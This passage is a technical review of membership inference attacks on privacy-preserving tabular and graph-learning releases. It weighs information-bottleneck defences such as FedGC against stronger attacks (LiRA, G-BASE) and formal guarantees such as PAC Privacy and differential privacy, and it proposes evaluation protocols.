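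In *Privacy-Preserving k-NN Graphs with Autoencoder-Based Representations for Sensitive Features*, Oliveira, Pimentel and Marcacini turn a table into a graph. They encode each row, link it to the seven rows with the most similar features, and share only the links. The attacker knows the private attributes (sex, plus race in two of the datasets) for 10% of the people and predicts them for the rest. The table gives the attack's accuracy, and its last column gives the accuracy an attacker could achieve from the attributes' overall frequencies alone.

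| Data | Graph from all columns | Private columns deleted | Graph from encoded rows | Frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 90.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 70.1% |
| Adult (census) | 96.0% | 76.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% |
| Student (school grades) | 88.5% | 63.4% | 60.1% | 58.8% |

On COMPAS, encoding the rows protected the attributes no better than deleting two columns did. On Adult, encoding worked better than deletion because other columns, such as family relationship, also reveal a person's sex. The adversarial penalty barely changed the attack's accuracy on Adult, which was 64.5% without the penalty and 63.9% with it at full strength, so nearly all the protection came from training the features to predict the label. This result conflicts with Alsulaimawi and Liu's ablation, and suggests that whether compression hides an attribute depends on how closely that attribute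 is tied to the label. Oliveira and colleagues do not test membership inference either. Every row in the original table has a node in the shared graph.

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) presents a commercial system from Integrated Quantum Technologies. Its encoder stays with the data holder and adds no noise. On the Ames table of house sales, the encoder reduced 282 columns to 14 features. A linear model using those features explained 94% of the variation in prices, compared with 93% using the original columns. The other datasets are images of digits and YearPredictionMSD, a table of about 515,000 songs. The main privacy claim is that nobody can reconstruct a record from its features, and the simulated attacks include attempts to do so.

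Preventing reconstruction would not by itself hide membership, because a membership attacker already has the record. Heavy compression also does not stop the attacker from checking whether the record fits the encoded data. Samuelson counts 64 bits for each encoded digit image, down from 6,272, but 16 bits are enough to give each of 60,000 training images a different code.

### Rare combinations, outliers and small tables

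Tables can expose individuals even when a bottleneck works well on average, partly because their columns can combine in so many ways. Five columns with ten categories each allow 100,000 combinations. If each of 10,000 patients were equally likely to have any combination, about 90% would have one that no other patient shared. Real patients cluster in common combinations, so those with unusual ones stand out.

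The bottleneck objective can reward the encoder for giving a rare patient a unique code. Suppose the classifier gives the patient's true label a probability of only 10%, and a unique code would raise this to 90%. The patient's cross-entropy would then fall by 2.2 nats. Singling out one patient in 10,000 takes about 9.2 nats of information, but at γ = 0.01 this adds a penalty of only 0.092. The unique code lowers the total loss as long as γ is below about 0.24, which is far above the values that gave the best accuracy in Alemi and colleagues' experiments. It would also be hard to detect from the average penalty, which rises by less than 0.001 nats.

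Rare categories can also leave a trace in the encoder, because each category gets its own column of ones and zeros. If only one patient has a certain diagnosis, the prediction error changes the first-layer weights for that diagnosis's column only when training reaches that patient. The column's existence may also reveal that somebody in the table had the diagnosis. A hospital can avoid the second leak by taking its list of categories from a public codebook.

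Numerical outliers cause similar trouble during data preparation. If the hospital divides every age by the highest age in the table and publishes that maximum with the encoder, it reveals one patient's age. Fixed limits, such as 0 to 100 with older patients counted as 100, avoid this because they do not depend on any patient's data.

Small tables make both the defence and its evaluation harder. The Student table has 395 rows. Splitting it as in the Inf2Guard experiments would leave about 197 members for training and only about 40 non-members for testing the attack. Even if the attack produced no false positives among those 40, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 7%, so the test cannot show whether an attacker can identify a few people with near certainty.

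### The missing experiment

None of these five systems applies a plain variational bottleneck to a table that the holder then releases, so their results do not show whether compression alone would hide such a table's members. Texas100 would suit a direct test because a third of it is more than 22,000 rows.

1. Divide the table at random into members, records for the attacker to practise on, and non-members that nobody uses until the final test.
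2. Train Gaussian encoders of the same size on the members, varying only γ. Add an encoder with fixed noise and no penalty, and one trained on other people's records.
3. Release one noisy set of features per member, with the label. In a separate version, release the means.
4. Let one attacker train several kinds of model on the release, including random forests, and run membership inference on them. Let another encode each target's record and search the release for the closest row. Test both attackers with the real encoder and with an imitation.
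5. Report accuracy on new patients and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with separate results for patients who have rare combinations.

If the attacks weakened as γ rose and nothing else changed, compression would be the cause. If they were just as weak against the encoder with fixed noise, a hospital could use the noise without the bottleneck. The comparison with the encoder trained on other people's records would show how much of the leak comes from the encoder's training and how much from the patients' released rows.

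## Would stronger attacks find members that the published tests missed?

A release that withstands one membership attack may still leak to a stronger one. The published tests of RM-GIB and FedGC, the two graph systems with an information bottleneck, used only the kind of shadow-model attack that Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2016. Newer attacks find far more members in undefended GNNs. The attack on FedGC may also have scored low because it queried the model with features in the wrong format, rather than because the bottleneck removed information.

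### Judging each record against itself

The shadow-model attack applies the same standard to everyone. It learns what a typical member's prediction looks like, so it tends to flag people as members when the model predicts their outcome with confidence. But some people are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for this. Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced it in the same 2021 paper in which they recommended reporting true-positive rates at very low false-positive rates.

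1. The attacker trains many shadow models and includes the patient's record in about half of them.
2. The attacker notes the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the patient's true label, and converts it to log(*p*/(1−*p*)), which tends to follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the results from models that trained on the patient, and another to the rest.
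4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its answer to the same scale as *t*, and calculates

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(t;\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal N(t;\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}})}$$

Suppose models trained on an unusual patient give that patient's true label a probability of about 95%, and models trained without the patient give it 50%. On the converted scale these averages are about 3 and 0, and we assume a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the target model gives 92%, or about 2.5, that answer is 20 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. A routine patient might get 99% from every model, so 99% from the target model would not help determine membership. The shadow-model attack would probably still rank the routine patient as more likely to be a member.

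Carlini, Chien and colleagues reported that LiRA was about ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. An "offline" version needs less compute because it uses only shadow models trained without the patient's record.

Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, derive an attack from Bayes' rule that does not assume a normal distribution. If members and non-members are equally common, the score of their simpler attack, BASE, reduces to

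$$P(\text{member})\approx\frac{p}{p+\bar p}$$

where *p* is the probability that the target model gives to the true label and $\bar p$ is the average over the shadow models. For the unusual patient, $\bar p$ is about 72% and the score is 0.56. For the routine patient it is 0.50.

### An attack that uses the neighbours

In a GNN, training on one patient also changes the predictions for that patient's contacts. Lassila and colleagues prove that the best possible attack on a node has to take this into account. It replaces the node's loss ℓ with

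$$S_v=\ell_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}m_u\bigl(\ell_u^{\text{with }v}-\ell_u^{\text{without }v}\bigr)$$

The sum covers every node *u* close enough to influence the prediction for *v*, and $m_u$ is 1 if *u* is a member and 0 otherwise. The attacker queries the model about each contact twice, once with the patient's links and once without them.

The attacker does not know which contacts are members, so the exact attack would average over every possible combination and train new shadow models for each. The practical version, G-BASE, samples a few combinations and uses the same shadow models for all of them.

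The table compares three attacks on undefended GNNs, each using 128 shadow models. The last three columns give the share of members flagged at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would flag 1%. The classifier attack is a strengthened version of the shadow-model attack.

| Graph | AUC: classifier | AUC: LiRA | AUC: G-BASE | Flagged: classifier | Flagged: LiRA | Flagged: G-BASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
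| Cora | 72.3% | 89.2% | 78.4% | 4.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Citeseer | 74.3% | 91.6% | 83.5% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 26.0% |
| Pubmed | 50.8% | 56.6% | 63.1% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Flickr | 50.4% | 55.0% | 59.9% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

On Pubmed and Flickr, the classifier attack did little better than guessing against undefended models, even though G-BASE detected a leak. An AUC near 50% from a classifier attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. The attacks differ most when few false positives are allowed. On Citeseer, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 27.9% of members and the classifier attack flagged 1.0%.

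No attack was best on every graph. LiRA was much stronger on the two small graphs when it had 128 shadow models. With only eight, its AUC fell to 53% on Pubmed and 51% on Flickr, while G-BASE reached 63% and 60%. Lassila and colleagues attribute LiRA's uneven results to how well the normal distribution fits each dataset and model.

These gains may not carry over exactly to the bottleneck systems. Lassila and colleagues left non-members out of the training graph, whereas the non-members in the RM-GIB and FedGC tests were in the graph but had no true labels. Lassila and colleagues also tested BASE on images but not on tables.

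### The attacks in the bottleneck papers

The tests of RM-GIB and FedGC include neither LiRA nor a Bayes-optimal attack. Of the systems covered so far that train an encoder to hide membership, only Inf2Guard was tested against a likelihood-ratio attack, and that attack did not retrain the encoder for its shadow models.

Yan and colleagues used a single shadow model trained directly on real nodes, while the target model learned from a small synthetic graph. This difference alone does not defeat the attack, because the version without a bottleneck had the same difference and the attack's AUC still reached 87% on Citeseer.

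The attacker also had relatively little data on the large graphs. In ogbn-arxiv, only 29,799 nodes belong to neither the training set nor the test set. If the attacker split these equally between shadow members and non-members, the shadow model trained on about 14,900 nodes, compared with 90,941 for the data holders. A shadow model trained on so few nodes probably overfits more than the target, so the attack classifier is trained on a larger difference between members and non-members than the target shows.

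### Did the attacker encode the queries?

FedGC's server fits the condensed graph to the hospitals' encoded features, so a model trained on that graph is meant to take encoded features as input. The attacker has the original features. Yan and colleagues write that the attacker feeds the target node and its neighbours into the model, but they do not mention encoding the features first, even in the more detailed description of the attack in the version they posted in May 2024. Encoded and original features have the same number of columns, so the model would run on either without an error.

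An attack can fail because its input is in the wrong format, even if the defence removes no information. Suppose a hospital's "encoder" only reorders the columns of its table. A model trained on the reordered table memorises patients exactly as before. An attacker who submits records in the original order gets meaningless predictions for members and non-members alike, so the attack's AUC falls to about 50%. If the attacker works out the new order, the attack works as well as it would without the encoder.

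Two remarks by Yan and colleagues are consistent with such a mismatch. They write that FedGC moves the features into a new space and that this prevents the attacker from inferring membership. They also attribute the weaker attack at large γ to the encoded features becoming less similar to the originals. A larger γ may therefore increase the mismatch as well as the compression, so the sweep over γ is weaker evidence that compression weakens the attack than it first appears.

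However, FedGC's design limits the mismatch. The frozen classifier learned from original features, so an encoder that only reordered the columns would fail. A model trained on the encoded features may therefore give sensible predictions for original features too, but how sensible is unknown. A Cora document's original features are mostly zeros, while its encoded features are 1,433 noisy numbers that the penalty pushes towards a standard normal distribution.

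The high accuracy in the same experiments does not rule out a mismatch either, because it comes from the fine-tuned models, not the attacked model. A simple check would be to measure how accurately the attacked model classifies the attacker's queries. If it classifies them poorly, the low AUC is weak evidence of privacy. Anyone can check this by rerunning the attack both ways with the public implementation, BUPT-GAMMA's *FedGC*.

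The problem does not affect RM-GIB or Inf2Guard. In both, the attacker submits an original record and the data holder's own system encodes it.

### A test with a matching encoder

A fair test of FedGC would assume that the attacker knows the defence and builds a matching encoder. The server, which Yan and colleagues treat as the attacker, could do this easily because it chooses the initial weights of the hospitals' encoders and helps to train the frozen classifier. It lacks only the hospitals' data. A curious hospital is in an even better position because it has trained such an encoder itself.

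The attacker also needs similar data to practise on. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) studies attacks by one participant on the others when several data holders train a GNN together, and reports that public graphs with a similar structure can be used for this. The attack would then run as follows.

1. The attacker splits a similar graph into members and non-members and applies the complete defence to the members, including the pseudo-labels, the encoder and the condensation.
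2. The attacker trains a model on the resulting condensed graph, encodes the practice members and non-members, and learns how the model's answers differ between them.
3. The attacker encodes the real target and its known neighbours with the imitation encoder, and submits them to a model trained on the hospitals' condensed graph.
4. The encoder adds noise, so the attacker repeats step 3 with fresh noise and averages the answers.

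The evaluator should run the attack three times, once with the original features, once with the imitation encoder and once with the hospitals' real encoders. If the AUC stays near 50% in all three cases, a wrong input format cannot explain the attack's failure. If the AUC rises sharply with the real encoders but not with the imitation, the protection depends on keeping the encoders secret. If it also rises sharply with the imitation, the original test overstated the protection.

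### Defences against attackers who adapt

Evidence from related attacks suggests this precaution is necessary. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning* (Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues, 2024) tested five defences for participants who share gradients, including a variational information bottleneck. It compared a static attacker, who knows the data distribution and the training method but not the defence, with an adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence.

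One of the defences releases only the sign of each number in the gradient. A static attacker, who has trained on full gradients, may be unable to interpret the signs, but an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, can train on signs instead. Li and colleagues found that most of the heuristic defences worked against static attackers but that adaptive attackers could easily bypass them, which they call "security through obscurity". Differentially private training performed consistently against both attackers, but preventing the attacks completely often took so much noise that the model was no longer useful.

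An attacker with only 100 practice records inferred a hidden property of a batch of records from the Adult census table with an AUC of 92%. Attackers who saw gradients from several rounds could combine them to become more confident, and FedGC's server could try the same.

Li and colleagues studied inference of attributes, group properties and users' identities, and deliberately excluded membership inference. Their results are a reason to test FedGC against an adaptive attacker, but they do not show that such an attacker would succeed.

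*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-evaluated five membership inference defences that lack formal guarantees, and concluded that the original tests had underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten. It found that such tests use weak attacks, average over all records instead of looking at the most vulnerable, and omit comparisons with practical differentially private training. None of the five defences was an information bottleneck, but the RM-GIB and FedGC tests also use weak attacks and average over all records.

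### How the choice of training nodes changes the measured risk

Even a strong attack can give a misleading result if the test graph differs from the hospital's. Researchers usually pick training nodes at random, but a hospital that traces contacts starts with a few patients and follows their links. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) compares random selection with snowball sampling, which starts with ten nodes from each class and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours. Snowball sampling favours well-connected nodes and covers some regions of the graph much better than others. In the experiments, it often made the model generalise worse.

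An attack's success also depends on the links the attacker submits, because the same trained GNN can give different predictions for a patient depending on which contacts are included in the query. Khosla found that including links between training and test nodes raised test accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test performance. The links also had a strong effect on the attack, but they helped it in some settings and hindered it in others, and the attack sometimes became more successful without a wider gap. A hospital therefore cannot rely on the gap instead of running the attack, or assume that the result for one set of links holds for another.

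Snowball sampling is more likely to include a patient with 20 contacts than a patient with one, so an attacker who knows the wider network can guess membership better than chance without seeing the release. An evaluator needs to measure the accuracy of this guess separately. Otherwise, the test counts information the attacker already had as leakage from the release.

Public benchmarks can cause the same confusion. The standard split of ogbn-arxiv puts papers published up to 2017 in the training set and those from 2019 onwards in the test set, so an attack that seems to detect members might partly be detecting older papers. FedGC's tests used this kind of fixed public split, so the reported variation between runs reflects randomness in training but not the choice of members.

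### An evaluation protocol

A hospital could test a condensed graph as follows before releasing it. The same steps, except those about links, work for a table.

1. **Draw new members for every run.** Put half of the available patients in the graph, label as many of them as in the planned release, and leave the other half out completely. Report separate results for labelled members, unlabelled members and outsiders. Repeat this 64 times, with random selection in one series and the hospital's real method of collection in another.
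2. **Run the whole defence each time.** Train new labelling models and encoders, and condense a new graph. Each run can then serve once as the target and 63 times as a shadow for the others.
3. **Use several attacks.** Include the shadow-model attack for comparison with earlier papers, then LiRA, BASE and G-BASE. Add a baseline that sees only the public network and not the release. Run the attacks with original features, an imitation encoder and the real encoders, and with different amounts of knowledge about the links.
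4. **Give the evaluator every advantage.** Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, distinguish an attack mode, in which the attacker tunes the attack on similar data, from an audit mode, in which an auditor tunes it with the true list of members. A hospital has that list and should use it to estimate the worst case.
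5. **Report confident identifications.** Give the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, along with the AUC and the variation between splits. A single test with Cora's 1,000 test documents allows only one false alarm at 0.1%, so the evaluator has to combine many runs.
6. **Look for the most exposed patients.** Calculate an AUC for each patient, as Knolle and colleagues did. With 32 runs that include the patient and 32 that do not, this figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so among thousands of patients a few will exceed 70% by luck. Identify the most exposed patients in half of the runs and check them in the other half. Also add artificial patients with rare combinations or wrong labels. Li and colleagues use such "canary" records to estimate the worst case for attribute inference.
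7. **Compare defences at the same accuracy.** A model that has learned less usually leaks less. Tune the alternatives until they are as accurate as FedGC, including pseudo-labels alone and an encoder with fixed noise but no compression penalty.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks with similar overall success identified different members. The evaluator should therefore also count how many patients at least one attack identifies. This requires a stricter threshold for each attack, because four attacks that each falsely flag 0.1% of non-members could together flag 0.4%.

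The running time depends mainly on the size of the graph. At the speed Yan and colleagues report, 1,000 rounds of condensation on Cora take about six minutes, so 64 runs would take roughly six hours, plus the time to train the encoders. On ogbn-arxiv, one complete run takes about 5.7 hours, so 64 runs would take 15 days. Eight runs, which would take less than two days, are enough for a first test with G-BASE but not for reliable results about individual patients.

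## Does a limit on mutual information guarantee membership privacy, and does added noise do better?

An attack that fails in a test may succeed in a stronger form, so a data holder would prefer a proof that covers every attack. Yan and colleagues offer one for FedGC, based on the mutual information between a hospital's original graph and the condensed graph. Their main inequality is correct, but for any useful release it is too loose to guarantee anyone's privacy. Mutual information can support a real guarantee if it is measured between the release and who was included in the data, and if the holder adds enough noise to keep it small.

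### Information about a record and about membership

The bottleneck penalises I(Z;X), but protection against a membership attacker depends on I(M; release), the information the release contains about who was a member.

Suppose a register lists 1,024 people with distinct records. A hospital has used a random half of these records, and outsiders can submit any record to the hospital's encoder. The table compares two extreme encoders.

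| Encoder | Information about the submitted record | Information about membership |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data; returns every record unchanged | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Trained on the patients; returns 1 for a patient and 0 for anyone else | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second encoder has learned to mark its training records, and the bottleneck penalty would not discourage this. Every patient gets the same value, so among the patients the feature contains no information about the record. A Gaussian encoder could do the same by giving every patient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people outside the training set a mean of 5. The patients' distribution would match the prior exactly, so the penalty on the training records would be zero. This encoder would be useless for predicting labels, but a milder version arises whenever training makes members' features differ in position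 from those of new records.

A few people can be exposed even when the average information leaked per person is low, as in the earlier example of the selective attack, so a limit on the total is safer. When people enter the data independently, the information about the whole membership list is at least the sum of the information about each person, so a limit of 0.01 bits on the total also limits each person to 0.01 bits.

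Jha, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility*, use this total to limit how much of the membership list an attacker can recover. Let *D* be the dataset, drawn from a pool of *n* people, and let *R* be the release. The probability that the attacker makes more than α mistakes is at least

$$\frac{H(D)-I(D;R)-1-\log_2 V}{n-\log_2 V},\qquad V=\sum_{k=0}^{\alpha}\binom{n}{k}$$

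Suppose a coin flip for each of 1,000 people decides whether they are in the data, and the release contains 100 bits of information about the results. An attacker who guesses everyone's status then has at least a 90% chance of making at least one mistake, and at least an 81% chance of making more than 100. But the release could still state the status of 100 named people within this bound, because the attacker would have to guess the other 900.

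Jha and colleagues also report correlations of 0.955 to 0.996 between attack success and estimated mutual information on three image collections. Their estimator treats each image as one sample and compares it with the model's activations, so it measures information about a record's contents, whereas their theorem concerns information about the whole dataset.

### FedGC's proof, step by step

In the proof, an attacker tries to reconstruct a hospital's original graph and incurs a loss of at most *L*, depending on how wrong the guess is. The attacker's gain is how much seeing the condensed graph reduces the average loss.

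1. Seeing the condensed graph changes the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the possible original graphs. The gain is at most 4*L* times the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities, which is half the sum of their absolute differences.
2. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Averaging over all possible condensed graphs gives

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;2\sqrt2\,L\sqrt{I(\text{original graph};\text{condensed graph})}$$

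3. By the data-processing inequality, the condensed graph cannot contain more information about the original than the transformed graph does. Yan and colleagues argue that minimising this information is equivalent to minimising the bottleneck's compression term.

The inequality in step 2 has the same form as the one Makhdoumi and colleagues proved for the privacy funnel. If the attacker's loss lies between 0 and 1, the gain can never exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 when the information is 1/8 nat (0.18 bits), so it rules out nothing above that level. For a membership guess with even odds, the bound stops being informative at 1/32 nat, because the attacker is wrong half the time before seeing the release and so can gain at most 0.5.

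The transformed graph exceeds these limits because each hospital leaves its links unchanged. If *A* stands for the links, *X* for the original features and *Z* for the encoded ones, then

$$I(A,X;\,A,Z)=H(A)+I(X;Z\mid A)\;\ge\;H(A)$$

If every arrangement of Cora's 5,429 links among its 2,708 documents were equally likely, their entropy would be about 59,000 bits. The bound on the gain would then be 571, although the gain cannot exceed 1. For a holder with a tenth of the nodes and a tenth of the links, the entropy would still be about 4,000 bits. Real links are more predictable than random ones, but their entropy would have to be below 0.18 bits for the bound to fall below 1.

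The condensed graph may reveal far less than this, since the hospitals never send out the links. The proof cannot show how much less, because its limit is based on the transformed graph. Yan and colleagues drop the entropy of the links because they treat it as a constant. This is valid for choosing the best encoder, but a guarantee depends on the full value, including that entropy.

Step 3 also assumes that the encoded features are independent of the links, although FedGC computes them by averaging over neighbours. Suppose two patients have no other contacts, and each has an original value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If they are linked, averaging gives both the same encoded mean, so different means rule out a link. Without a link, their means differ half the time. FedGC's noise makes this dependence harder to detect but does not remove it.

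The argument can survive without the independence assumption. The features' information about the original features, given the links, is never more than the bottleneck's compression term:

$$I(X;Z\mid A)\;\le\;I(A,X;Z)$$

If the attacker already knows all the links, the entropy term disappears and the bottleneck penalty limits the rest. But this limit applies to the whole graph, so a holder with 271 documents could keep only about 0.0005 nats per document to stay below 1/8 nat in total. Specifying a document's class takes 1.9 nats, so features that meet the limit would be useless for classification.

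The proof also assumes that the server computes the condensed graph only from encoded features and links, but the hospitals use labels to calculate the gradients for each class, so information about labels can reach the release in a way the proof doesn't cover. The theorem and the experiment also concern different private information, because the tested attack looks for the nodes with true labels, while the original graph in the proof contains only features and links.

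The proof still supports the defence's general approach, because reducing the information in the encoded features lowers the most anyone can learn from them about the original features. But it does not give a hospital a usable limit on the success of a membership attack.

### PAC Privacy

PAC Privacy, short for "probably approximately correct", does rest its guarantee on mutual information. In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2023) define the membership version as a game. The data holder draws a random subset from a pool of records, for example by including each record with a probability of 50%, then runs a procedure on the subset and publishes the result. The attacker knows the pool, the sampling rule and the procedure, and has unlimited computing power to guess which records were in the subset.

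Let *p*₀ be the best possible chance of guessing one person's status correctly before the release, and *p*₁ the chance afterwards. Then

$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\;\le\;I(\text{subset};\text{release})$$

With a prior of 50%, a budget of 1/128 nat limits the attacker's success rate to 56.2%. The inequality in FedGC's proof would allow 75% for the same budget. The limit applies to each person in the pool because the budget covers the entire subset rather than an average record.

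The holder meets the budget by adding noise.

1. Draw many subsets at random and run the complete release procedure on each.
2. Measure how much the output varies from subset to subset, and in which directions.
3. Run the procedure on the real subset and add Gaussian noise. If the variance of the output in direction *i* is λᵢ and the budget is *B*, the variance of the noise in that direction is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{2B}$$

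The procedure can be a black box, since the holder only has to run it repeatedly. When the output is a single number, a budget of 1/128 nat requires noise with eight times the output's standard deviation. If a hospital publishes an average blood pressure whose standard deviation across subsets is 0.5, the noise needs a standard deviation of 4. If the average's standard deviation were only 0.05, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.4.

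Releasing many numbers can require much more noise. If 1,433 features varied equally and independently, the noise on each would need to be about 300 times that feature's standard deviation. Xiao and Devadas point out that real outputs often vary mainly in a few directions, in which case the noise need not grow with the number of features.

The noise rule is also conservative. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* that it uses the budget exactly only if the noisy output has a normal distribution. For example, an output that is either −1 or 1 cannot reveal more than 0.69 nats, so a budget of 0.7 nats needs no noise, but the rule adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.85. Zhang and Vorobeychik propose choosing the noise through a game between the data holder and an attacker, and report a better balance of privacy and utility.

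The main limitation for a hospital is that the guarantee requires people to be included in the data at random, and people do not become patients at random. The hospital can meet this requirement by using a randomly chosen half of its patients, but the guarantee then covers only which half a patient was in, not whether someone is a patient.

Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, make this point about a related guarantee, which limits how accurately an attacker can tell who was in the random half of a pool that the holder used. They describe a release that contains no information about which half the holder used, yet clearly reveals who was in the pool. They conclude that a holder should use such a guarantee only if membership of the pool is not private. For a cancer cohort, pool membership is usually the fact that needs protection.

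### Private answers and labels

In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) apply the method to a model that answers queries. They form 128 subsets of the data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and train a model on each subset. They choose one subset at random as the real training set and keep the choice secret.

For every query, all 128 models predict a class. The system adds little noise if they agree, because the prediction then reveals almost nothing about which subset is real, and more if they disagree. It returns the class with the highest noisy score.

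An attacker can choose later queries based on earlier answers, so noise calibrated for someone who has seen nothing would be too weak. After each answer, the system works out how likely each subset now looks to an attacker who knows the earlier queries and answers, and calibrates the next noise to those probabilities. Zhu and colleagues prove that the total information leaked grows by at most one budget per query, even if the attacker chooses the queries to extract as much as possible.

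On CIFAR-10, the system classified 87.8% of images correctly with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query. Over a million queries, the total was about 0.0002 nats, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.1%.

The same method can produce a model or dataset to share. Zhu and colleagues used 210,000 private answers to label public ImageNet images, then trained a new model on them. It reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with membership inference success limited to 50.5%. Further processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so the holder could publish either the new model or the labelled images. A hospital would need public records that resemble its patients' records, and the guarantee would again cover only the choice of subset.

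### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does not require random inclusion. It compares any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and requires for every set *S* of possible releases that

$$P(\text{release from }D\in S)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{release from }D'\in S)+\delta$$

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. The guarantee covers whether a person was in the hospital's data, even if the attacker knows every other record. It also limits any attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ.

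The next table gives the limits implied by each guarantee, assuming that half of the people tested are members and δ is zero. Guessing would score 50% in the second column and 0.1% in the third.

| Guarantee | Highest attack accuracy | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
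| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| PAC Privacy, 1/128 nat | 56.2% | 2.8% |

The PAC Privacy budget limits attack accuracy more tightly than ε = 1 does, but allows about ten times as many confident identifications. This is because mutual information is an average over possible releases, so a procedure that states one patient's membership in 1.1% of its releases and reveals nothing in the others stays within the budget. Differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 forbids such a procedure.

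Neither guarantee prevents an attacker from noticing that someone resembles the patients in general. Izzo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts blood pressure for people with a chronic disease. If the disease changes how blood pressure depends on other measurements, anyone can check whether a person fits the model and infer whether they resemble the patients. The model must allow this inference to be useful, and the inference works equally well on patients whose records were not used for training.

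*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) shows what formal protection requires when the holder of a private table wants to release data. The holder splits the table among several copies of a pretrained model, which makes predictions from the example rows it is given. The holder then generates artificial rows from the permitted range of each column. The copies vote on a label for each row, and the holder adds noise to the votes. If the agreement is strong enough, the holder publishes the row with the winning label. Each patient's data goes to only one copy, so it can change only one vote per artificial row.

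On five small tables, balanced accuracy averaged 76.7% without privacy, 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies for each class, so guessing scores 50%. The stronger guarantee, ε = 1, removed most of the tables' usefulness. Existing methods for generating differentially private synthetic tables did worse, at about 52% for both values of ε.

Wahdany and colleagues also ran a likelihood-ratio attack on one of the tables, which held credit records. Without protection, the attack flagged 10.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With either setting, it did little better than guessing. But at ε = 10, the formal limit on the share of members an attack could flag at that rate is practically 100%. A holder who chooses that setting is mostly relying on the attack failing, as with an information bottleneck. The tables had between 748 and 5,404 rows, and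 the same noise would matter less with more data, because the holder could use more voters.

### Graphs and unequal starting odds

DP-SGD, the usual way to train a model with differential privacy, caps each training example's effect on an update and then adds noise. In a two-layer GNN, however, a patient's features affect the examples of everyone within two links. If a patient can affect 20 examples besides their own, capping each example separately allows the patient up to 21 times the intended influence, which a valid guarantee has to account for.

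The attacker's starting odds also vary. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a definition that includes them. It limits the odds that a node is a member after the attacker has seen the release:

$$e^{-\varepsilon_L}\;\le\;\frac{P(\text{member}\mid\text{release})}{P(\text{non-member}\mid\text{release})}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon_R}$$

Suppose that under snowball sampling, a patient with many contacts has an 80% chance of inclusion and one with a single contact has a 10% chance. If a release is three times as likely when a given patient is a member as when they are not, the probability of membership rises from 80% to 92% for the first patient and from 10% to 25% for the second. Differential privacy would treat the two cases alike, since it limits only what the release adds to an attacker's prior knowledge.

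The separate limits let a holder protect membership more strictly than non-membership. But no defence can lower the attacker's odds below the odds set by the sampling. In the example, the first patient's odds are still four to one even if the holder releases only noise.

Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 shadow models to estimate these limits for Cora and Citeseer. With a quarter of Cora's nodes chosen at random for training, their central estimate of ε_R for an ordinary GCN was 5.4, or odds of about 220 to 1 for the most exposed nodes. Adding noise to the model's outputs reduced it to 3.2, or about 25 to 1. These estimates are uncertain, and the first ranged from 4.2 to 8.2.

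With snowball sampling, an estimate that ignored the starting odds was 11, while ε_R was 6.1. The nodes with the strongest signals tended to be the least likely to be selected, so the attacker was less certain about them than the signal alone would suggest.

These are measurements, and Yıldırım and Khosla leave designing mechanisms that guarantee such limits to future work. They also consider node membership poorly defined when the whole graph is available in training but only some nodes have labels, as in both the FedGC and RM-GIB tests.

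### The noise baselines in the bottleneck experiments

FedGC and RM-GIB both performed well against noise-based defences, but neither comparison shows how a bottleneck compares with a properly calibrated guarantee.

Yan and colleagues replaced FedGC's encoder with Laplace noise on the gradients that each hospital uploads, using a privacy budget of ε = 1. On Citeseer the attack still reached an AUC of 85.1%, compared with 87.2% without a defence. If ε = 1 had covered the whole release, no attack could have exceeded an AUC of 73.1% on a fair test. On the other four graphs, the noise changed the AUC by between 0.1 and 5 points. Accuracy barely changed either, and on Citeseer it was 0.6 points higher with the noise than without a defence.

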